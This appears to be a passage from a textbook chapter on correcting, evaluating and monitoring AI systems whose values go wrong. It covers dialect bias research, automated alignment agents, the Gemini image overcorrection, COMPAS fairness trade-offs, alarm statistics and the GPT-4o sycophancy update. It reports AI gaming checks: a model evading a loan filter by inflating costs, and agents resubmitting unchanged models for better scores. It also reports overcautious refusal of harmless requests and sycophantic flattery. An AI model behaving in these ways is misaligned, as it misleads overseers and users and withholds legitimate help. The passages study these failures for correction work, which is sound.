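The bank should revise its intended values if an unforeseen harm shows that one was missing. In Van de Poel's example, an AI system unexpectedly discriminates, and its designers may have to add fair treatment or freedom from bias to the values they design for. Somebody must then change the design too, because adding a value to a list of requirements does not change the system.

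Changing only how people use a system means getting them to follow the existing use plan, because a new use plan counts as redesign. The makers of a general-purpose chatbot invite people to ask it almost anything, so hardly any question counts as misuse, and the makers can seldom blame the users.

### Six kinds of correction

| Correction | What speaks for it | Usual side effect | Sign that it failed |
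|---|---|---|---|
| New label or training objective | The system does well by its objective and serves people badly | Worse predictions of the old target | Scores still disagree with an independent measure of the real target |
| New data | The records leave out some people, or never separate the goal from a stand-in | The new examples bring dispositions of their own | The fault returns in cases unlike the new examples |
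| Further post-training | The model can do the right thing but often doesn't, and repeating the first training costs too much | More refusals, and less attention to instructions | Answers to direct questions improve, but results on disguised tests do not |
| Technical norm around the model | The harmful action is easy to specify and has to stop at once | The norm also blocks legitimate actions | The model reaches the same result by a permitted route |
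| New institution or use plan | People can recognise the error when they see it | Extra work and delay | Reviewers approve nearly everything, including known errors |
| Withdrawal | The harm is serious and nothing else would stop it in time | People lose the benefits too | Users switch to a substitute with the same fault |

A new label repaired most of the hospital algorithm's bias because the old label was the cause. The bank's fault has several causes, so it may need several corrections. The quickest would be a technical norm, such as a filter that blocks any recommended loan more than 10 per cent above the costs in the customer's plan. But the model would keep its disposition towards larger loans, and might start telling café owners to plan for a bigger oven, which would raise the planned costs and let the larger loan pass the filter.

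The bank could also have an adviser check every recommendation. If the assistant recommends too large a loan in 45 per cent of cases and advisers catch four out of five, the share that reaches customers is

0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09.

Advisers who earn a commission on each loan may check less carefully. If they catch only one in five, the review lowers the share only from 0.45 to 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36. The bank would therefore have to end the commissions before relying on the advisers.

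Instead of withdrawing the whole product, the bank could stop the assistant from discussing loan amounts and let it comment on the rest of the plan, or it could go back to an earlier version if a sound one exists.

### Hidden dialect prejudice

Developers usually try to correct faults in language models with further post-training. Research on dialect shows that this can remove the visible part of a fault and leave the rest.

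Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, gave language models tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in standard American English. The prompts never mentioned race. For each trait, such as "lazy" or "intelligent", the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave it as a description of the writer. One can express the comparison as the average over all pairs of

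log [ p(trait | African American English) / p(trait | standard English) ].

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.002 after the African American English version and 0.001 after the other, that pair contributes log 2 ≈ 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the trait more with African American English.

The hidden associations were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded in experiments, although most of the models described African Americans favourably when asked outright. Dialect also affected decisions in imaginary trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence. The models convicted in 68.7 per cent of trials when the words were in African American English and 62.1 per cent when they were in standard English.

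Hofmann and colleagues tested whether human feedback helped by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with its successor, GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the open associations rose from −0.22 to 1.05. The average for the hidden associations went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could easily be due to chance.

These models are no longer current, and the two may have differed in more than human feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) avoided the second problem by doing the training themselves, applying three methods of preference training to the same model, Llama 3 8B. None of the methods changed the pattern of hidden associations much, while the open ones were easier to shift. The team also translated its training data into African American English, in case the model had seen too little of the dialect,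 but the overall pattern persisted. In that pattern, the model linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits to African American English.

Barnhart and colleagues trained on general data about helpfulness and harmlessness, so their result doesn't show whether training aimed at dialect would do better. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested such training by fine-tuning a model to give a tweet in African American English the same ratings, for traits such as politeness, as its standard English counterpart. The gap shrank for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement did not hold consistently when it rated both versions side by side. Bias was also generally larger side by side before the fine-tuning, though not in every Llama model the team tried. An employer who ranks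 applicants against each other needs a correction that works in side-by-side comparisons.

Some evidence suggests that post-training can make hidden bias worse. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. When they asked outright whether the model agreed with statements linking "black" to weapons, guilt or other negative things, the share of biased answers fell from 49.6 to 8.1 per cent. When they asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the share rose from 64.1 to 91.4 per cent, where 50 per cent would show no bias. They suggest that the post-trained model treats "black" in such a list as a colour, so whatever it learned about avoiding racism has no effect. In a smaller Llama model, replacing the activations for these words with activations from a prompt plainly about race reduced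 the biased share from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent.

But if the model treats the words as colours, its pairings may not reveal much about its bias against Black people. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the biased share was 38.5 per cent, below the neutral level. The 91.4 per cent figure is therefore less alarming than it looks. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports a more modest result for two small Llama models. During alignment training, their explicit bias fell while their implicit bias stayed about the same.

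More recent work shows that the dialect problem persists. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, presented ten open models with 260 statements in four varieties of English and measured the probability of adjectives that a landlord, neighbour or future roommate might use. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, did better than standard American English when the prompt concerned tenants, but worse as the relationship became closer. A language model produced the Nigerian sentences. The study also measured probabilities rather than decisions, so it does not show how many tenants such a model would turn away.

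Post-training may fail here partly because the tools used for correction have the same fault. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models often disfavour texts in African American English. Further training with such a reward model could strengthen the prejudice, so developers should first check the reward model with matched pairs of texts.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

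Post-training has a better record when developers can measure the fault directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods to correct ten failures, including deception, social bias and sycophancy (going along with a user's stated belief even when it is false). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and corrected small open models with two to seven billion parameters.

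Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, using what all five had learned. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to train on answers from a stronger model. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method had closed:

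c = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which punishes a method for neglecting any one benchmark. Closing 80, 80 and 5 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 55 per cent, but a geometric mean of

(0.80 × 0.80 × 0.05)^(1/3) ≈ 0.32.

According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not used. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced almost all the failures in longer conversations that another model generated to provoke them.

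For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent, but the researchers' figure is an average over six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one, according to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine those methods.

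A monitoring program found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the methods that the study reports came from the 39 attempts.

The main limit for unintended values is that the agents need a benchmark, and people only write benchmarks for dispositions they have noticed. The study also leaves out some known problems, such as political bias. Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report progress on that problem with a similar agent in *A3*. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the corrections survive extensive further training on other tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents spot, leaving everyone confident in a correction that has failed. The warning is about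 tasks whose results are hard to check, but it also applies to benchmarks that measure the wrong thing.

### A correction that overshot

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, a few weeks after introducing the feature. Users had asked for German soldiers from 1943 and received pictures of Black and Asian people in uniform. Requests for America's founding fathers produced similar results. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because a user who asks for football players may well want a range. Google had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

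Google was trying to correct a real fault in earlier image generators, which often showed nearly all doctors or managers as White men. But its correction increased variety even when that made pictures historically inaccurate. The pictures of soldiers would have passed a test that measured only how varied the people were. Google needed to test pairs of requests, such as "a doctor" and "a German soldier in 1943", where the first should produce varied people and the second historically accurate ones.

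Withdrawing the feature was a reasonable stopgap because it stopped the false pictures at once and left the rest of the chatbot available. But it also stopped harmless pictures of people, and Google did not begin to restore the feature until late August. Gao and colleagues suspected a similar overcorrection in hiring, where several newer models favoured the groups that an older one had disfavoured.

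### When two kinds of fairness conflict

Better tests could have helped Google achieve both variety and accuracy, but in other cases no amount of testing or training can satisfy two demands at once. US courts have used COMPAS, a commercial program, to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared its scores with later records from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of White defendants had received a medium or high risk score. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that such a score meant much the same for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and White defendants who received one went on to reoffend.

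Both sides had a point, and the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why the program could not satisfy both. Suppose it flags some people as likely to reoffend. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. The predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and the false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. In a group of N people, it correctly flags (1 − FNR) · p · N. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) · N people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

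FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

Now suppose that the predictive value is 70 per cent and the share of missed cases 30 per cent in both groups, but that the base rate is 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. Then

group A: (0.5/0.5) · (0.3/0.7) · 0.7 = 0.30;

group B: (0.3/0.7) · (0.3/0.7) · 0.7 ≈ 0.13.

With 1,000 people in each group, the program wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people in group A who would not reoffend, and 90 of the 700 in group B.

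A court could equalise the false-positive rates by flagging more people in group B. This would help nobody in group A, and the court would wrongly flag 210 people in group B instead of 90. Only half of those flagged in group B would reoffend. If the court flagged fewer people in group A, the program would miss more people in that group who reoffend. Retraining cannot remove the conflict, because the formula holds for any program. As long as the base rates differ and the program makes mistakes, equal predictive value and equal shares of missed cases imply unequal false-positive rates.

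The base rates may be inaccurate because courts and researchers see new arrests or charges, not all new crimes. If the police arrest people in group A more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 50 and 30 per cent comes from using arrests or charges as the label. A better label might then narrow the conflict, but would not necessarily end it.

Tzeng and Dignum (2025) remark in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* that reconciling values is a normative problem and not merely one of optimization. The right correction may depend on what happens to the people the program flags. If they are jailed before trial, some people who would not have reoffended lose their liberty because of the program's mistakes, which is a strong reason to want equal false-positive rates. If they are offered help with housing or work, a wrong flag does little harm, and it matters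 more that the offers go to people who need them. A court that cannot make the scores fair in both senses can still reduce the harm from unfairness by changing how it uses them.

### Judging the result

Developers should repeat the test that revealed the fault and add tests that played no part in the repair. Chen and colleagues showed why when they let agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in the text a model processes. The winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0 per cent and −11.9 per cent on two others, so the model had become worse on one of them. The bank should likewise test its corrected assistant on business plans that the developers have never seen, and on requests that do not mention loans.

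The evaluation also has to check values that the correction did not target. A model can score well on a test of harmful requests by refusing everything. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1 per cent of the gap on such a test, while methods that did not closed 28.6 per cent. In the worst cases, the model complied with only 6 per cent of harmless requests.

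Smaller side effects are easier to miss. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. All ten reported methods passed, yet the instruction-following score fell in all ten cases, and by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. The check used 200 prompts, too few to establish a drop of that size in a single case. But if the methods had no effect on instruction-following, the chance that all ten scores would fall is about

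(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

This is only a rough figure, because some of the methods started from the same model, but the side effect is probably real.

The check rejected a method only if the damage was certain, but anyone who intends to use the corrected model wants to know that any damage is small. The bank should decide in advance how much damage it will accept, and adopt the correction only if the tests rule out more than that. This takes more data. If a model follows instructions about 60 per cent of the time, comparing two versions on 200 prompts each leaves a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 2,000 prompts each, or fewer if both versions answer the same prompts and the bank compares the answers pair by pair.

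The bank cannot test every value this carefully, so it should begin with those that the correction is most likely to harm. Suppose further post-training reduces the share of customers whom the assistant advises to borrow too much from 45 to 5 per cent, but raises the share whom it advises to borrow too little from 4 to 30 per cent. The correction would do very well on the original test, even though a café that runs out of money before its first summer is no better off than one that cannot repay its loan. The bank should also check whether the assistant has become more reluctant to help, whether it treats customers who write poor English as well as before, and whether it still points out mistakes in customers' plans.

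An assistant that no longer pushes people into debt is probably worth having even if it is slightly less obedient, and the bank can say so openly when it records the decision. The record should name the value that the correction serves and the tests that the new version passed. Otherwise, a later team may notice only that the assistant follows instructions less well than it used to, and remove the correction to improve the score.

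## Monitoring and redesigning a system in use

The bank's record may stop a later team from removing a correction, but the assistant's advice can still get worse without anyone meaning to change it. The developer may release a new version of the model, or customers may learn which words get them a larger loan. The bank therefore has to keep checking the assistant for as long as people use it.

### What changes when a system "learns"

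People use the term "self-learning" for several kinds of change in AI systems. Some models update their parameters from live data, as the spam filter did when the mail company retrained it every week. Other models keep the same parameters between releases, but the finished system still changes because of its memory, instructions or users.

| What changes | Example | How to notice it |
|---|---|---|
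| Parameters, through live data | A spam filter retrains on last week's reports | Test each update before it goes live, and check some cases that the system did not select |
| Parameters, through a new version | The developer replaces the bank's model | Give both versions the same requests and compare the answers |
| Memory | An agent remembers that an unreasonable refund earned a high rating | Test the agent with a copy of its current memory |
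| Instructions | The bank tells the assistant to be more encouraging | Log every edit and repeat the tests after it |
| Users | Customers learn to call every plan ambitious | Review a random sample of real conversations |

To monitor the assistant, the bank needs both fixed test requests and real conversations. Only real conversations can reveal a change in the customers, but on their own they do not show whether the customers or the assistant changed. If the assistant answers the fixed requests as before but recommends too large a loan to more real customers, the customers or their circumstances have probably changed.

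A model that learns from live data is harder to monitor because its decisions affect the data. Umbrello and van de Poel imagine a tax department whose neural network picks out declarations for closer inspection and learns from the inspections that find fraud. Even if the department removes ethnicity and postcodes from the data, the network may develop an unforeseen bias that nobody can detect by examining the network.

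Suppose that 5 per cent of declarations are fraudulent in each of two districts, and that the department happens to make 600 of its 1,000 inspections in district A. It will find about 30 frauds there and 20 in district B. If the system then divides next year's inspections in proportion to the frauds found, district A gets 600 again, and the unequal split continues even though fraud is equally common in both districts. The department can discover this by also inspecting some declarations chosen at random, because the system's earlier decisions do not affect that sample.

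### Designing for a system's whole life

Van de Poel gives three reasons why technology has unintended consequences. The designers may have been careless, they may have had no way of knowing what would happen, or the outcome may have depended on later events and other people's choices. Careful design helps with the first problem but much less with the other two. The consequences of an AI system are also less settled at release than those of most technology, because the system keeps changing afterward. He concludes that people must monitor such systems in use and be able to intervene.

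Umbrello and van de Poel apply this conclusion to value sensitive design, a method that Batya Friedman and others developed to account for values in technology. In their version, designers analyse the context, identify the relevant values, turn these into design requirements, and build and test prototypes. Testing continues throughout the system's life. If the system stops serving a value, or affects one that the designers had not considered, they repeat the phases.

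They also distinguish values that a design should promote, such as health, from values that it must respect, such as privacy. Designers should promote the first kind as much as they can, while the second kind sets limits that the system may not cross. This distinction also helps those monitoring a system decide how urgently to act. If a system promotes health less than its designers hoped, the fix may be able to wait for the next release, but a system that starts to reveal patients' records should be stopped at once.

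Umbrello and van de Poel's example is an app that Germany's Robert Koch Institute introduced in April 2020 to track the spread of Covid-19, using data such as heart rates from people's smartwatches. The crisis made immediate release tempting, but they would have preferred small trials followed by larger ones, as with new drugs. A purely technical test would not reveal effects that depend on how people behave. Dutch scientists warned, for example, that a contact-tracing app might make people feel safe and keep less distance from each other. The advice to start small is sensible, but Umbrello and van de Poel applied their method to the app only on paper, after its release. The example therefore does not show that the method would have found problems that the institute missed.

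### Meta-values

Van de Poel adds meta-values, which limit how a system may change. His main candidates are reversibility, adaptability, transparency and accountability. For the bank, these mean that it can return the assistant to an earlier state, still modify it, and find out how and why it changed, and that somebody answers for the change.

Reversing a change to a system does not undo everything the system has done. The bank can restore the assistant it had in March, but customers who borrowed too much in April still owe the money. Transparency about change is also different from being able to explain a single decision. The bank may know why the assistant recommended a loan of 60,000 euros today but not why it recommended 40,000 for the same plan a month ago.

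Van de Poel does not include fairness and avoiding harm among his meta-values, although it is hard to imagine wanting an unfair or harmful system in the future. He leaves them out because what counts as fair or harmful depends more on context, and is more likely to change, than what counts as reversible. The dispute over COMPAS illustrates his point. If a court had permanently built equal predictive value into the program, it could not later switch to equal false-positive rates if it decided those mattered more. Fairness is still a value to design for, but people have to be able to revise the requirements that express it.

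However, this is only a difference of degree, because new values can also conflict with reversibility. In *Understanding technology-induced value change*, van de Poel (2022) summarizes an article he wrote with Olya Kudina and suggests that the early internet was based on values such as remembering and storing everything. Some people suffered as a result, for example by losing a teaching job over an old photograph, and court cases against Google around 2014 helped establish a "right to be forgotten". An early internet company that had bound itself to keep every version forever could not have respected a request to delete data. Similarly, a saved version of a model may contain traces of data that somebody has since asked the company to delete.

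### Who may change an unchangeable norm

Van de Poel wants designers to build the meta-values into AI systems "in an immutable way", for example as technical norms. Training cannot achieve this, because further training can alter any of a model's parameters. A more promising option is a separate program that saves a copy of the assistant before each update and blocks the update if the copy cannot be saved. The model cannot change this program if it has no access to it, but the bank's engineers can, so designers can make a norm unchangeable for the system but only difficult to change for people.

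Following a norm may not be enough to secure the value behind it. The bank could have a copy of every version but be unable to run any of them, because the developer has switched off the old model or the bank's new database does not work with it. The bank should restore an old version every few months to check that it still can.

Somebody also has to decide when to revise the norm. Van de Poel calls for new institutions for responsible experiments with AI but does not say who should have the last word on meta-values. Tzeng and Dignum want AI systems to adapt as human values evolve, but also leave open whose values should come first and who should decide. The company that runs the system should not decide alone, because it will be most tempted to drop reversibility when keeping old versions is expensive. The bank could require a waiting period and the agreement of someone outside the project,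 such as a customer representative, before any safeguard ends, but neither should be needed to stop the assistant in an emergency.

Van de Poel also argues that designers should let people intervene in ways the designers did not plan. He admits that this makes misuse easier and that safety sometimes matters more. Some chainsaws, for instance, run only while the user presses both the rear handle and a switch above it, which keeps the user's hands away from the chain. The same reasoning supports letting the bank's staff stop the assistant freely while restricting who can rewrite its instructions.

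### When the values change

Van der Weij and colleagues distinguish five kinds of value change that matter for design. A new value can emerge, as sustainability did. An existing value can become relevant to a technology, as health became relevant to wind turbines once studies linked their noise to illness. Priorities can also shift. Car designers first focused on the people inside the car and later gave more weight to cyclists and pedestrians. The meaning of a value can change too, as when people who once associated privacy with a room of their own came to associate it with their data. Finally, a value can stay the same while the requirements based on it change. For example, the European Union's ban on battery cages made the requirements for animal welfare stricter.

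A company that measures only the values on its original list will miss some of these changes. 4TU, a federation of Dutch universities of technology, gives the example of ride-sharing apps, which need to respect values such as privacy and transparency. The apps' contribution to violence against women, including rape and murder, became clear only once people used them, and counting privacy breaches would not have revealed it. Some time later, better driver screening, an emergency button and a way to share a ride with trusted contacts addressed the problem. The bank should therefore let customers complain in their own words and have someone read the complaints that fit no existing category.

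Van der Weij and colleagues also recommend a program called ValueMonitor, which traces values in texts about a technology even when the writers do not name them. It can show what people have begun to care about, but not whether they have good reason to. Van der Weij and colleagues focus on values supported by moral reasons, and mention new information, experiences and moral problems as sources of change. If customers start to prefer flattery, the bank should ask whether any of these led to the new preference before it redesigns the assistant.

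Designers can prepare for value change by making a product easy to modify, or by letting people use it in different ways, like a thermostat that they can set by hand. Van der Weij and colleagues also suggest "value robustness", which means choosing a design that does well on average under several possible sets of values. Suppose car X scores 9 for protecting its passengers and 3 for protecting pedestrians, while car Y scores 7 and 6. If the passengers' safety counts for 80, 50 or 30 per cent of the total, the average scores are

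car X: (7.8 + 6.0 + 4.8) / 3 = 6.2;

car Y: (6.8 + 6.5 + 6.3) / 3 ≈ 6.5.

Car X is better if passengers get 80 per cent of the weight, but car Y is more robust. This result depends on which weightings the designers include, so they still need some idea of how priorities might change.

### Setting an alarm

The bank should settle six things before anything goes wrong:

1. Indicators, such as the shares of customers whom the assistant advises to borrow too much or too little.
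2. A baseline, which is the level of each indicator during a period when the assistant worked acceptably.
3. An alarm level, at which somebody has to act.
4. A reviewer, who investigates alarms and earns no commission on loans.
5. Saved versions of the model, instructions, memory and filters, stored together.
6. A named person on duty who may restore an earlier version without asking permission.

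The bank has to save the parts together because a fault can come from their combination. For example, the bank's instructions made the fine-tuned model's bad advice much more common. If the bank restores an old model but keeps the new instructions, it may create a combination nobody has tested.

The alarm level depends on how many cases the bank can check. Suppose further corrections have reduced the share of customers whom the assistant advises to borrow too much to 2 per cent, and the bank wants to notice a rise to 3 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. Writing p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of cases it needs in each period is about

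n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 3,800.

If the assistant advises 200 customers a week, the bank needs 19 weeks to collect that many cases for each period. An adviser who spends ten minutes on each case would need more than 600 hours to check them. Detecting a rise from 2 to 6 per cent takes only about 370 cases per period, which the bank can collect in less than two weeks. The bank can therefore detect a sudden, sharp decline quickly, but a slow one may go unnoticed for months.

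If the bank already knows the 2 per cent figure almost exactly from a long record, it needs only about 1,750 new cases to detect a rise to 3 per cent. Small groups of customers are still hard to monitor. If one customer in ten writes poor English, collecting 3,800 of their cases takes 190 weeks, so the bank would do better to submit test plans written in poor English.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If nothing has changed and the bank makes 52 independent comparisons in a year at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

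1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93.

A stricter level of 0.1 per cent reduces this chance to about 5 per cent, but the bank then needs about 8,300 cases per period to detect the rise from 2 to 3 per cent. It could use two alarm levels, a sensitive one at which the reviewer looks more closely and a stricter one at which the person on duty restores the earlier version.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had far more data than the bank when it released a faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reports that 500 million people were using its chatbot, ChatGPT, each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer OpenAI account from 2 May, describes how the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

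OpenAI uses several reward signals in post-training, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is plausible, but neither account gives measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

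Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, which generally looked good, and tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's own guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the release process had no specific test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

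The trial with users was poorly suited to finding the fault because it measured users' ratings, preferences and habits, and the update had trained the model partly on such ratings. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well when people rate it, much as the hospital algorithm did well when tested on how accurately it predicted cost. OpenAI had enough users to detect even a small rise in sycophancy, but it needed an indicator that did not depend on their approval.

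The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use, internal signals and users' feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the model's system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. OpenAI had replaced one version with another, so the model had not disembodied a value through its own adaptation.

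The episode illustrates the value and limits of reversibility. OpenAI could act within days because it still had the earlier version. But restoring that version only returned sycophancy to its previous level, which neither account reports, and could not undo what people had done on the chatbot's advice. OpenAI also observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. The same amount of flattery can do more harm when people ask about their marriage than when they ask about a spreadsheet, so a change in how people use a system can make a previously acceptable level of sycophancy unacceptable.

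OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to announce even small updates.

### What the law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems (the companies that put them on the market) to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lives. If a high-risk system keeps learning after release, Article 15 also requires its developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, as in the tax department's inspections.

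A provider must have a system assessed again after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not foreseen in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. The hiring company could thus plan for monthly retraining without needing a new assessment each time, but it would probably need one if it started using the model to decide whom to dismiss.

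The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many of these duties, including the one on feedback loops. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. The date for post-market monitoring is less clear. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the duty began to apply to AI in some regulated products. The amended text supports this date because it does not postpone Article 72. But it does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so a manufacturer could argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor yet. According to a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026), the European Commission must also publish guidance on post-market monitoring.

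Most high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect need to comply only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption for existing systems could discourage repairs. A company that sold biased hiring software in 2027 might avoid a major redesign in 2028, because the redesign would bring the software under the Act. It is also unclear whether a model that has changed greatly through its own learning has changed in "design", a question similar to whether training counts as design.

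In the United States, medical device manufacturers can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise these plans in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without new applications. For example, a plan might allow a manufacturer to retrain a tumour detector on images from new scanners if the retrained detector misses no more tumours than before. But manufacturers cannot plan for a disposition that nobody expects the detector to acquire, so they still have to check how it performs in hospitals.
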